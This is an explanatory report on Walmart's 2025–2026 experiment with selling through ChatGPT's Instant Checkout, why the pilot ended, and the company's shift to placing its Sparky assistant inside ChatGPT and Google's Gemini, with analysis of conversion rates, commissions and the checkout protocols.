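# Walmart's exit from ChatGPT Instant Checkout and its move to the Sparky assistant, 2025 to 2026

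## Chatbot shopping and Walmart's position before autumn 2025

Between October 2025 and the end of 2026, the American retailer Walmart tried two ways of selling through AI chatbots. On October 14, 2025, Walmart (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. From November, some ChatGPT users could buy about 200,000 Walmart products without leaving the conversation, through an OpenAI feature called Instant Checkout. Walmart ended this pilot in March 2026, saying that products sold inside ChatGPT had converted at a third of the rate of products that people bought by clicking through to its website. It then began placing its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and later inside Google's chatbot, Gemini. The Gemini launch followed an agreement with Google that Walmart (2026) had announced on January 11, 2026.

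### How an online sale proceeds

The shopper first sees a product in a list or a search result, then opens its page, which shows the price, photographs and reviews. The shopper then adds the product to the cart and goes to the checkout to give an address, pick a delivery option and pay. The retailer then delivers the goods.

Shoppers drop out at every stage before payment. *Analyze Enhanced Ecommerce data*, a Google help page for an older version of its web analytics service, lists the likely reasons. Shoppers who leave at the product page may have found the description unconvincing or too technical. Those who leave after filling a cart may be comparing prices between shops. At checkout, the usual causes are a complicated form, a required login, or an unexpected shipping charge.

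The most quoted figure for these losses, from Baymard Institute's *Cart Abandonment Rate* (2026), is that 70.22% of carts never become orders. It is a plain average of 50 studies published between 2006 and 2025, with results from 55% to 84%, so the decimals mean little, but "about seven in ten" seems safe. Many of those carts were never close to a sale. In Baymard's survey, 42% of US online shoppers had abandoned a cart because they were just browsing or not ready to buy. Excluding that answer, 40% had left because of extra costs such as shipping and tax, 20% because delivery was slow, 19% because they did not trust the site with their card details, 18% because the site wanted them to create an account, and 17% because the checkout was too long or complicated. The analytics firm Contentsquare separates out the people who enter the checkout and then leave, and puts their share at 25% to 40%.

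A checkout that already holds the shopper's address and card can remove the need to fill in a long form or create an account. It does not lower shipping charges or speed up delivery, the two most common complaints, and it may make shoppers more worried about their card details if it belongs to an unfamiliar company.

### Conversion rate and average order value

Retailers summarize this process with two ratios. The first is the conversion rate:

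conversion rate = number of orders ÷ number of visits

A shopping site's conversion rate is the number of orders divided by the number of visits. A visit is a continuous period of activity on the site, which typically ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, so one person can make several visits in a day. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) found a mean conversion rate of about 3.3% across 973 shopping sites.

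Purchases inside a chatbot involve no visit to the retailer's site, so their conversion rate has to be calculated by dividing by something else, such as the number of people who saw the product in the chat. Comparing that rate directly with a rate per visit would be a mistake because they measure different things.

The second ratio is the average order value:

average order value = total sales ÷ number of orders

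Definitions vary at the edges. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, leaves out taxes, shipping, discounts and later returns. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the number of orders and leaves sales per visit:

(orders ÷ visits) × (sales ÷ orders) = sales ÷ visits

A shop with 1,000 visits, 30 orders and $2,400 in sales has a conversion rate of 3% and an average order value of $80, so each visit brings in an average of 0.03 × $80, or $2.40. A second route to the same shop that converts at 1% would need an average order of $240 to bring in as much per visit. Comparing the two routes requires both figures because the conversion rate, as the software company Sitecore points out, counts a small sale the same as a large one.

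### Buying through a chatbot

Agentic commerce is shopping in which an AI assistant finds, compares or buys products for a person. In a click-out, the chatbot shows a product and the shopper follows a link to buy it on the retailer's site. In an in-chat checkout, which Walmart also calls native checkout, the shopper completes the purchase within the chatbot. In both cases, a business called the merchant of record is legally responsible for the sale, including payment, returns and tax. It may be a different business from the one whose site or app the shopper is using.

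Before autumn 2025, shoppers using ChatGPT generally had to leave it to buy anything. According to Kaiser and Schulze, the chatbot began offering links to relevant shops in August 2024. On April 28, 2025, OpenAI added product recommendations with images, reviews and direct links. Retail TouchPoints's *ChatGPT Adds New Shopping Features, but Still no Ads* (2025) lists the first categories as fashion, beauty, home goods and electronics. The feature was open to everyone, including people without an account. TechSpot reported that shoppers still had to pay on the merchant's website, and OpenAI said that it took no money for product placement.

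People had started asking chatbots about products largely because they already used them for other questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, put ChatGPT at 700 million weekly users by July 2025. It described using ChatGPT to find information, including information about products, as a very close substitute for web search. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of conversations in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the study. A chatbot also has an advantage over a search box for shopping, because a person can describe a need in ordinary sentences, get a comparison that draws on specifications and reviews, and then narrow the options with further questions.

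In a survey of more than 5,000 US consumers, published with Adobe's *Generative AI-powered shopping rises* in August 2025, 38% said they had used generative AI for online shopping. Research was the most common use, at 53%, followed by recommendations at 40% and finding deals at 36%.

Adobe reported that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but they started from almost nothing. On the sites that Kaiser and Schulze studied, ChatGPT accounted for less than 0.2% of traffic a year after the links appeared. They also cite an estimate that 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products a person could buy.

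Adobe found that the visitors who did arrive were also 23% less likely to buy than other visitors in July 2025, though the gap had narrowed from 49% in January. After adjusting for website, device and month, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links (links on other sites that earn a commission) were 86% more likely. Only paid social media advertising did worse than ChatGPT. Over the year, a larger share of ChatGPT visits led to a purchase, but the average order value fell, so sales per visit improved only moderately.

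This study probably understates ChatGPT's role in sales because its data credit each sale to the last link the shopper clicked. Someone who chose a vacuum cleaner with ChatGPT's help and then typed the shop's address into a browser would count as a direct visitor.

### Who wants the sale

A retailer gets more than orders from visits to its own site. It learns who the customer is and what else they looked at, and it can suggest other items and show ads that brands have paid for. According to TechSpot, Robert Hetu, a retail analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned that retailers could lose their direct relationship with customers, some customer loyalty, and valuable data if outside agents handled checkout. Losing these to a platform between the retailer and the customer is usually called disintermediation.

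Advertising was a particular worry, since an agent can pick a product without scrolling past sponsored listings. Hari Vasudev, chief technology officer of Walmart U.S., told *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2025 that "advertising will have to evolve," according to PYMNTS. But if Walmart stayed out of chatbots, a shopper who asked ChatGPT for a vacuum cleaner would still get suggestions, and they might all come from other retailers.

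OpenAI hosted conversations that led to purchases but earned nothing from sending buyers to retailers. Kaiser and Schulze note that during their study period, which ended in the summer of 2025, chatbot companies had introduced neither advertisements nor anything like affiliate commissions. Payments made inside ChatGPT would let OpenAI charge for completed orders and record which recommendations led to them.

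### Walmart's preparations

Walmart was a valuable potential partner for any chatbot shopping platform. It reported revenue of $681 billion in fiscal year 2025 and about 270 million customers a week. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) ranked it second among North America's online retailers and projected online sales of $153.88 billion for that year.

In *Inside Walmart's Strategy for Building an Agentic Future*, published on May 29, 2025, Walmart (2025) wrote that shopping with an agent was still much like a sophisticated web search with automated purchasing attached. For that to change, customers would have to train their agents by giving them budgets, sizes, and preferred brands and store locations, and by correcting them over time. Retailers and AI companies would also have to build connections through which a customer's personal agent could tell the retailer's internal agents what the customer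 needed. The retailer could then check whether it could meet the request and help complete the purchase. Walmart also expected to need advertising aimed at agents, which might be less influenced than people by an appealing photograph. It had not decided which actions an agent should take without human approval.

Walmart thought agents would be especially useful for essentials because people buy them so regularly. But in early evidence on chatbot referrals, Kaiser and Schulze found that visits from ChatGPT did relatively well on sites selling complex products and services, and poorly where the purchase was simple. These views don't necessarily conflict, since a link to a shop saves little effort on a carton of milk, while an agent that reorders the milk unprompted might save a lot. In mid-2025, though, ChatGPT mostly offered shoppers links.

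Walmart released its own assistant a week later. *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025), dated June 6, introduced Sparky as a smiling "Ask Sparky" button in the Walmart app, covering every product category. Sparky could find and compare items, summarize reviews and answer questions about a product's features. It could also look up which teams were playing that night and suggest a jersey, or check the weather at a beach and suggest what to wear. Customers still made the purchases themselves. Walmart promised to add automatic reordering, service booking and the ability to understand images, audio and video later. It also said Sparky would eventually answer "What's for dinner?" with a week of meal plans and put the ingredients in the cart.

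Less is public about the models behind Sparky. In October 2024 Walmart (2024) presented Wallaby, a series of language models that it trained on decades of its own data. It planned to combine them with other models, mainly for customer-facing services. A Walmart vice president told VentureBeat that employees were still testing Wallaby internally at that point. The May 2025 strategy paper described a shopping assistant similarly built on a retail-specific model trained on Walmart data and combined with others. Separate agents within the assistant handled narrower jobs, such as comparing items or personalizing suggestions. Sparky therefore probably uses Wallaby, but eWeek reported in 2026 that Walmart had not disclosed which large language model the assistant relies on.

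In July 2025 Sparky became one part of a company-wide plan. Suresh Kumar, Walmart's global chief technology officer, explained the reasoning in *All in on Agents*. Teams at Walmart had been building agents quickly, and people found them helpful, but a growing collection of separate agents was becoming confusing. Walmart would therefore put four "super agents" in front of them, each serving one group:

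- Sparky, for shoppers.
- An unnamed agent for store and office employees, covering matters such as schedules and sales data.
- Marty, for suppliers, sellers and advertisers, who could use it to manage onboarding, orders and campaigns.
- A developer agent, for building, testing and launching software.

A super agent takes a request and passes it to whichever of the specialized agents beneath it can handle it. Sparky's next step was to move from suggestions to actions. Del Rey (2025), in *Walmart—yes, Walmart—says AI agents are its future*, described a planned function that would assemble a weekly order of essentials from a customer's past shopping and place it once the customer approved. Kumar told Tech Brew that no agent, not even a super agent, would start with full access and full authority.

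Sparky competed with Amazon's Rufus and Instacart's Ask Instacart. Sawhney (2026), in the business school case *Walmart's Sparky*, writes that Sparky was meant to stand out for its ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks and its openness to other companies' agents. Kumar had described that openness to Tech Brew in the summer of 2025. Walmart was connecting its agents to data sources through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for linking agents to outside systems, and Kumar wanted Sparky to be able to pick up a shopping trip begun on another site.

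Walmart had not yet decided whether to let an outside agent complete the purchase. Vasudev told Del Rey that his team was building the technology to be as open as possible, but that the business side would choose any AI partners based on "the economics and the business model and the relationships."

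## September and October 2025: Instant Checkout and Walmart's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025, two weeks before Walmart announced that it would use the feature. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), people in the United States could use it on ChatGPT's free plan and on the paid Plus and Pro plans. At first, they could buy only from US sellers on Etsy. More than a million Shopify merchants were to follow "soon," including the cosmetics brand Glossier and the clothing brands Skims, Spanx and Vuori. InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) gave January 26, 2026, as the date when most Shopify merchants would be able to start selling directly through ChatGPT.

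An order could contain only one product. OpenAI planned to add multi-item carts, more merchants and more countries. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported, however, that shoppers outside the US would have to wait until at least 2026.

A shopper who asked ChatGPT for running shoes under $100 got a selection of products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. Pressing it opened a screen for confirming the order, delivery address and payment, and ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card they already used for their subscription. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called the term "agentic" premature, since a person still had to bring up the product and click the button. *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout*, from the market research firm Forrester, compared the feature to Buy With Pro, from the AI search company Perplexity. Both let people buy without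 visiting the merchant's site.

OpenAI promised that merchants could not pay for a place in the product results and that items with Instant Checkout would get no preference there. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them by factors such as availability, price, quality, whether a merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. Stores that sold many of the same products as their competitors, as Walmart does, therefore had a reason to join even if they would rather have had shoppers on their own sites.

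### One purchase, step by step

Instant Checkout runs on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. ACP specifies the messages that an AI assistant and a retailer's computers exchange during a sale. Stripe argued that businesses could not realistically maintain a separate connection to every new assistant, and that ACP would require only one. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator of the standard. Google announced its own standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026. Anyone could build with ACP, but selling inside ChatGPT also required OpenAI's approval and a series of technical tests.

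A sale begins with the product feed, a file in which the retailer lists its products with their descriptions, prices, stock levels, pictures and delivery options. Retailers can update the feed as often as every 15 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. Some fields are compulsory, while others, such as reviews, are optional but can improve a product's ranking. Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce* describes two switches that retailers can set for each product, one that lets it appear in ChatGPT's search and another that lets people buy it there. For example, a shop could sell phone chargers in the chat but send people who wanted a sofa to its website.

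At this stage the retailer learns nothing about any buyer. It controls the facts in the feed, but OpenAI controls whether ChatGPT shows the product, which competitors appear next to it, and what explanation comes with it.

When a shopper chooses to buy, ChatGPT opens a checkout session, a shared record of the order in progress. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* describes the messages exchanged. ChatGPT sends the retailer the product's identifier, the quantity and the delivery address, if it has one. The retailer replies with the current price, tax, delivery options and total, plus any warnings and links to its terms. This reply overrides the feed, so the price should be correct even if it changed ten minutes ago.

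Every time the shopper changes something, ChatGPT sends an update and the retailer recalculates the whole order. In a sample order from the specification, an item costs $3.00, tax adds $0.30 and standard delivery adds $1.00, for a total of $4.30. The shopper then switches to express delivery at $5.00, and the retailer sends back a new total of $8.30.

The retailer now knows what the shopper wants and, usually, where to send it, but not why they want it. These messages don't include the conversation, so a shoe shop cannot tell whether the shopper asked ChatGPT for marathon shoes or a cheap present, or which other shoes ChatGPT suggested. On its own website, it could have seen the shopper's search terms and the pages they opened. The shopper's name and email address are also optional until the final step, so if they give up before then, the retailer may be unable to send the usual abandoned-cart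 reminder.

The retailer also has little control over the checkout screen. ChatGPT uses its own design and fills in the retailer's prices and messages. The specification has no field for suggesting socks to someone buying shoes, or for showing an ad that a shoe brand has paid for.

To pay, the shopper gives card details to ChatGPT, and the retailer has to be able to charge that card without receiving its number. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details to the company that processes the retailer's card payments, along with an "allowance" that names one retailer, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a single-use token, a code that stands in for the card within those limits, and OpenAI passes it to the retailer. A thief who copied the token for the $8.30 order could not use it at another shop or for a much larger purchase.

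Stripe was the first processor to offer such tokens. Its version shows the retailer the card's brand and last four digits, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The retailer may also get scores for how likely it is that the card is stolen, that the bank will decline the payment or that a bot is using the card, each with a recommendation to continue or block. The retailer cannot use the token to charge the card again for a later order, and the assistant's side can revoke the token at any time before the retailer uses it.

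When the shopper confirms, ChatGPT sends the token with the buyer's name, email address and, if there is one, phone number. The retailer checks the order on its own systems and either accepts it, charging the card and creating the order, or returns an error. OpenAI's specification has error codes for out-of-stock products, payments declined by the bank, cards that require an extra security check, and purchases that require the customer to sign in.

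By this point the retailer has the contact details it would get from a guest checkout on its website, and it makes the final decision on the sale. If it refuses the order, it can't control what happens next, because the shopper is still in ChatGPT and can easily ask for the same product from another seller.

The retailer then ships the goods as it would for any other order. It is the merchant of record, so its name appears on the customer's card statement. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* also makes it responsible for refunds and for chargebacks, which are payments that a customer's bank reverses after a dispute. Each checkout session allows one address and one delivery option. A retailer that sends an order from two warehouses has to present both shipments as one option with one delivery charge.

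The retailer also has to tell OpenAI when it confirms, ships, cancels or refunds the order. OpenAI can therefore follow a purchase from the question that prompted it to the return of the product, while the retailer sees only what happens from the moment the shopper clicks "Buy".

Instant Checkout limited each order to one product, although the protocol allowed more. The specification represents the products in a checkout session as a list, so OpenAI had a format for larger carts from the start but had not yet offered them in ChatGPT. The limit would matter much more to a grocery seller than to a potter on Etsy.

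### Who kept the customer

OpenAI presented this as good for retailers, saying in its launch announcement that they would keep "full control of their payments, systems, and customer relationships." That is accurate for payments but only partly true for customer relationships, since the retailer got the buyer's email address without the browsing, suggestions or advertising that come with a visit to its site.

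About a week after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a different new feature, which let other companies put their own apps inside ChatGPT. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout*, he said that ChatGPT could have collected listings from the property site Zillow and displayed them in its own design. This might have been slightly easier for users, he said, but it would have been bad for the partner companies. OpenAI instead let each company take over the screen and had users link their accounts. Instant Checkout was closer to the design Altman had rejected for apps, because ChatGPT displayed the products and the checkout itself.

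The interviewer also noted that some social networks had tried checkouts inside their apps and dropped them because they converted less well than merchants' sites. Altman said he did not know why they had given up. He thought buying without leaving the app was better for everyone as long as the merchant kept a direct relationship with the customer, which he said was the case in ChatGPT. But he acknowledged that "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned."

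### The commission

Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase, which OpenAI described as small without publishing a rate. Shoppers paid nothing extra, and OpenAI said the fee did not affect prices or product results.

The idea was at least six months old. In March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company*, Altman suggested charging an affiliate fee of about 2% when people bought a product they found with Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool for longer investigations. He said OpenAI would never accept money to change a product's placement. He preferred the fee to advertising, which he did not much like. By July the plan had become a checkout inside ChatGPT with a commission on each order, according to a *Financial Times* report that Deccan Herald's *OpenAI working on payment checkout system within ChatGPT* summarized.

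The best-documented fee for ChatGPT checkout sales is the 4% rate for Shopify merchants, which became public in January 2026 when The Information quoted a Shopify spokesperson. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* explains that merchants would pay this to OpenAI on top of Shopify's own charges. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy via ChatGPT* (2026) added that selling through Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot remained free for the time being. Walmart's rate is not public, and a company of its size may well have negotiated a lower one.

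Merchants could also avoid the fee without disappearing from ChatGPT. InternetRetailing reported that a Shopify merchant that switched off in-chat sales would still appear in answers, with a link to its own website. A merchant that kept them on would be paying OpenAI for sales it could have made without the fee, unless more people bought through the checkout than would have bought through the link.

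OpenAI's need for the money is easier to establish. Its revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, nearly double the rate of the previous December, but it had lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to Deccan Herald. It was also committing to spend about a trillion dollars on chips and data centers, according to Stratechery, which cited the *Financial Times*. When Stratechery asked who would pay, Altman said he expected OpenAI's revenue to cover it. A commission could bring in revenue from people on the free plan, who pay no subscription, but only if they bought things.

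But at a 4% commission, OpenAI would have had to handle $125 billion of sales a year, about four-fifths of Walmart's projected online sales for 2025, to earn $5 billion, the size of its 2024 loss. OpenAI's head of e-commerce, Michelle Fradin, told CNBC that a "huge portion" of ChatGPT's users were shopping with it, as eWeek reported. Kaiser and Schulze cite a less encouraging estimate, that 2.1% of conversations were about shopping, although that is still a very large number of conversations. Etsy's sellers alone were unlikely to bring in that much money, so OpenAI needed big retailers.

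### The agreement of October 14

Walmart was the first retailer of that size to sign up. The announcement also covered Sam's Club, Walmart's membership warehouse chain. Customers of both would soon be able to plan meals, restock essentials or discover new products by chatting with ChatGPT, then buy through Instant Checkout, with Walmart handling the rest.

Doug McMillon, Walmart's chief executive, presented the agreement as a break from online shopping that had for years consisted of "a search bar and a long list of item responses." He expected shopping with AI to be personalized, take account of context and use more than text. McMillon said Walmart was pursuing this both "with Sparky and through partnerships," so it was keeping its own assistant while working with OpenAI. Altman's statement was more modest, saying he hoped to make everyday purchases "a little simpler."

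The rest of the announcement was mostly about AI inside Walmart, which didn't depend on selling through ChatGPT. The company was giving teams ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and was among the first to adopt OpenAI's training certificates for employees. It also said AI had cut up to 18 weeks from the production of fashion items and helped resolve customer service problems up to 40% faster.

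Walmart released few details about the sales. It gave no launch date beyond "soon," and it did not list the products or disclose the commission. It also did not say whether the limit of one product per order would apply, or what OpenAI could do with information about Walmart's customers.

Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI, product and design, gave more details in an interview in Transport Topics' *Walmart Partners With OpenAI to Power ChatGPT Shopping*. He said the service would start that fall and cover clothing, entertainment, packaged food and other goods, including some from outside sellers on Walmart's marketplace. Customers' existing Walmart or Sam's Club accounts would link to ChatGPT automatically. That promise was ambitious because the buyer details in OpenAI's published specification include only a name, an email address and a phone number, with no field for a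 store account or membership.

Fresh food was not included, partly because people tend to buy similar things every week. This reason is slightly odd, since Walmart had argued in May that shopping agents would be most useful for regular purchases, and the announcement promised help with restocking. A likely explanation is that a weekly grocery order is easier to repeat in Walmart's own app, which has the customer's past orders, than to assemble from scratch in a chat.

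Much of the press coverage described a more capable service than the one OpenAI had launched. Axios' *Walmart taps OpenAI for "AI-first" shopping through ChatGPT* gave "plan a weeknight taco dinner" as an example of a request that could go from suggestions to checkout in one step. Alleyne (2025), in *Walmart Bets on OpenAI to Power Next-Gen AI Shopping*, described ChatGPT finding everything for the tacos "from ground beef to tortillas" and putting together the full grocery list. A shopper could not have bought that dinner under the October 2025 rules, which excluded fresh food such as ground beef and would have required separate orders for the tortillas, salsa and taco seasoning.

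Walmart's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, their biggest one-day gain since April, and closed at a record high. Transport Topics' *Walmart on Path to Trillion-Dollar Status After OpenAI Pact* put the company's value at more than $854 billion, so the day's rise had added about $40 billion. By the next day its value had passed $870 billion, according to *Walmart is heading toward a trillion-dollar market cap* (Carroll, 2025). It is hard to see how commissionable sales of packaged food and clothing through a chatbot could justify such an increase by themselves. Investors probably expected Walmart to benefit from AI in general.

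Three analysts praised Walmart for being early, though they had no sales figures to go on because nobody had yet bought anything from Walmart through ChatGPT. David Bellinger of the bank Mizuho told clients that Walmart was "clearly ahead of the curve," while other retailers had been slow to adapt or had even tried to block the programs that AI companies use to read websites. He saw Walmart on its way to a value of a trillion dollars, which almost no companies outside technology had reached. Paul Lejuez of Citigroup called the partnership "unique," even though OpenAI already had agreements with Etsy and Shopify. Michael Lasser of UBS expected the partnership to set Walmart apart as more people used ChatGPT to find products, Transport Topics reported.

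A week later, Simon (2025) argued in a *Fortune* commentary, *ChatGPT just became a shopping channel*, that Walmart was ready for the change and most retailers were not. To show how fast shoppers were moving, Simon wrote that one in five referral clicks at big retailers such as Walmart already came from ChatGPT. Referral clicks are visits that arrive through a link on another site, and they usually exclude people who come from a search engine or go straight to the store's address or app. A fifth of them can be a very small part of a retailer's traffic, which would fit the tiny share of visits that Kaiser and Schulze had measured.

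## November 2025 to February 2026: the pilot and the agreement with Google

Walmart's products went on sale inside ChatGPT in November 2025, though the exact day is unclear. On November 20, in Walmart's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Doug McMillon said that the partnership "will allow" customers to buy through ChatGPT, so most shoppers probably could not do so until the last ten days of the month, around Black Friday. He said shopping in ChatGPT would start "relatively simplistically with the checkout process" and become more closely connected to Walmart later.

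### What the pilot offered

Shoppers could buy about 200,000 products without visiting Walmart's site, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart: ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than website*. In a March 4 interview transcribed in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), Daniel Danker said that a typical Walmart supercenter has 150,000 to 180,000 items and that Walmart's marketplace had almost half a billion. The pilot therefore covered slightly more products than a typical supercenter holds, but roughly one in every 2,500 that Walmart could sell online.

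Only some ChatGPT users in the United States had access. In the same conversation, they could buy some goods, such as protein powder, within ChatGPT, but they still had to follow a link out of it to buy many others, including televisions.

Walmart products appeared among ChatGPT's other results, and shoppers paid for the ones in the pilot on the usual Instant Checkout screen. Danker said in March that people could buy this way "literally without ever visiting Walmart," and called it the most rudimentary version of shopping through a chatbot. In the replacement, he said, customers would be logged in, and Walmart would know what was already in their carts and whether they were members. He presented all of this as new, so the automatic account linking he had promised in October was probably missing from the pilot or did little for shoppers.

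Even people who followed retail closely may not have noticed the new checkout. At an investor conference on January 13, 2026, the interviewer, Joseph Teklits of the communications firm ICR, described shopping with ChatGPT as choosing from a few options and then clicking through to the retailer's website. Danker did not correct him, although some users had been able to skip that last step for almost two months.

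### What people bought

Shoppers mostly did not use the checkout for the meal planning and restocking that Walmart had advertised in October. Danker told Teklits, in Walmart's *ICR Conference* (2026), that Walmart had thought people might start with either the things they bought most often or things they bought rarely and needed to research. The pilot had "very much gone down that second path," he said. People already had a routine for their weekly groceries and came straight to Walmart.

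His example was someone who wants a television but doesn't know what size will suit the wall or whether it will work with a games console. The example is odd because televisions were not available through the in-chat checkout. He may have been including people who followed a link to Walmart's site, or imagining a typical customer. His general claim agrees with Kaiser and Schulze's finding that visits from ChatGPT did relatively well for complex products.

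Teklits also asked whether some groups were using these tools more than others. "I don't know yet on the demographics," Danker replied, adding that it was a little early. Walmart could presumably have matched many buyers' email addresses to existing accounts, so there may have been too few orders to tell.

On March 4 Danker was more specific. He compared what people bought in three places:

- **The search box in Walmart's app**, which accounted for the vast majority of items added to carts. People used it for food and household consumables, and the top items were bananas, bread, milk and eggs.
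- **Sparky in Walmart's app.** Some customers used it to automate the weekly shop. Others used it to find things that are awkward to search for, such as a charger that fits their phone or tires for their car.
- **ChatGPT**, where the two top sellers were vitamin supplements and protein supplements.

Danker described the ChatGPT sales as coming from "Sparky inside of ChatGPT," but a few minutes later he said shoppers were still using native checkout, which Sparky had not yet replaced.

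### Where the purchases began

Danker thought that the supplements showed how the conversations had started. He suggested that a customer might have asked: "I just started taking GLP-1s. What do I need to know?" GLP-1s are a class of drugs for diabetes and weight loss. ChatGPT would have given advice about sleep, exercise and diet, and eventually recommended more protein, before showing a product. Danker called such purchases "additive" to what people bought in the app because, in his view, the customer had not set out to shop.

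This account is plausible, but Danker inferred it from the product the customer bought. He said the prompt "probably" began that way, and Walmart would not ordinarily have seen the conversation. Someone who intended to shop from the start and asked ChatGPT for the cheapest protein powder per serving would also end up buying a protein supplement.

Danker also held this view before there were sales to base it on. On November 21, in Walmart's *FY '26 Buyside Investor Call* (2025), he gave two examples of purchases that begin with a question. Someone might ask where to go camping and end up ordering a tent and a lantern, or ask how to get a wine stain out of a carpet and end up buying a stain remover. He used the wine stain example again in January. The supplements fit his theory, but many other products could have fit it too.

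The contrast with the search box is also weaker than it sounds. The pilot left out fresh food, so nobody could have bought bananas in ChatGPT, and televisions could not have topped a list of in-chat purchases either. The limit of one product per order, if it applied to Walmart, would have favored vitamins over groceries. A fairer comparison would use the same 200,000 products and measure whether supplements made up a larger share of orders in ChatGPT than on Walmart's own site. Danker gave no shares or order numbers, so even the size of supplements' lead over other products is unknown.

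### Were these additional sales?

Even if Danker was right about the prompts, that would not show that Walmart sold more than it otherwise would have. A person who learned from ChatGPT that they needed more protein might have added some to their Walmart cart two days later anyway.

There is some reason to think this happened. Danker said in the March interview that Walmart probably already knew the customers who would arrive from chatbots, because they had likely shopped in its stores or online. People taking GLP-1s may be especially likely to be Walmart customers, since Walmart runs pharmacies, and those who collect their prescriptions there already pass the protein powder in the store. John David Rainey, the chief financial officer, said on the November 21 call that these drugs were one reason for strong sales growth in Walmart's health and wellness business.

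In January, Teklits asked Danker whether sharing revenue with chatbot companies would reduce Walmart's profit margin. Danker did not give a rate, but compared the arrangement to paying for search ads. In both cases, he said, Walmart would assess whether the sales were "incremental," meaning whether it was reaching people when they would not have thought of Walmart, or just serving existing customers. He expected the sales to be incremental. By March he was calling the purchases additive, but he cited only the difference in what people bought, which does not show whether Walmart would have made those sales anyway.

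An experiment could measure the additional sales Walmart gets from offering its products with a checkout in ChatGPT. OpenAI would show the products and checkout to one randomly chosen group of users and hide Walmart's products from another. Walmart would then total each group's purchases over the next month or two, in stores, in the app, on the website and in ChatGPT. The difference between the totals would be the additional sales.

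For example, one group of 100,000 people might place 50,400 Walmart orders, 1,000 of them inside ChatGPT, while a second group of the same size places 50,000, all outside ChatGPT. Only 400 of the ChatGPT orders would be additional, and Walmart would have received the other 600 anyway. But Walmart would owe OpenAI a commission on all 1,000. If the orders were of similar size and the rate were the 4% reported for Shopify merchants, the commission would equal 10% of the additional sales.

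A real test would need much larger groups, because a gap of 400 in 50,000 orders could easily be chance. The companies would also have to match ChatGPT users with Walmart customers, which raises the privacy questions Danker discussed in January. Walmart could run a cruder version alone by removing a random half of its products from ChatGPT and comparing total sales of the two halves. This would probably overstate the benefit, since some shoppers would buy a listed Walmart vitamin instead of an unlisted one.

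A third group, who saw Walmart products with links only, would also be useful. Danker's examples support appearing in ChatGPT but offer little evidence about where the customer should pay. The person with the stained carpet could have followed a link to Walmart's site. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that links converted better than the in-chat checkout, but that comparison can't replace the experiment, because the two routes carried different products and may have attracted different shoppers.

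### The agreement with Google

Walmart announced its agreement with Google on January 11, 2026, while the ChatGPT pilot was still running. The companies planned to let people shop at Walmart and Sam's Club inside Gemini, first in the United States and later in other countries. Walmart would build the shopping experience itself and connect it to Gemini through Google's Universal Commerce Protocol.

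The announcement gave no launch date, but David Guggina, chief e-commerce officer of Walmart U.S., said the launch would come "in the coming months," as Kang (2026) reported in *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini*. The first selection would include clothing, entertainment, household consumables and food, but not fresh or frozen food. It would also exclude products from marketplace sellers, which made up most of Walmart's half a billion items. The ChatGPT agreement was broader on this point, since Danker had said in October that it would include some products from outside sellers.

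In other ways it was much more ambitious. A customer who linked a Walmart account to Gemini would get suggestions based on past purchases online and in stores. New items would join those already in the customer's Walmart cart, and membership benefits would apply. Walmart also promised to deliver hundreds of thousands of products in under three hours, sometimes in as little as 30 minutes.

Danker described the plan two days later. When a shopper picked a product, Gemini would call up Walmart's own agent, which would appear "like a window inside of Gemini" and complete the sale. He gave three reasons for this design. People very rarely buy just one item from Walmart, and a first purchase often leads to a full basket. Many customers are members who expect their usual delivery terms. And people tend to fill their carts over several days, adding dishwasher tablets when they run out, so a product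 found in Gemini could arrive in the same box as everything else.

OpenAI's checkout was poorly suited to all three. Danker did not criticize it in January, but he described what Walmart wanted from a chatbot. He said that with its own agent in the chat window, Walmart would receive customers while they were placing an order, not just the orders, and could offer them other products. This was also his answer to a question about disintermediation.

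Walmart would still depend on Google to show its products to shoppers. The announcement said that Gemini would "automatically include" Walmart products when they were relevant, but Danker told Teklits that ChatGPT and Gemini each used an algorithm to choose which products to show. He expected Walmart to appear often because of its prices, range and delivery speed.

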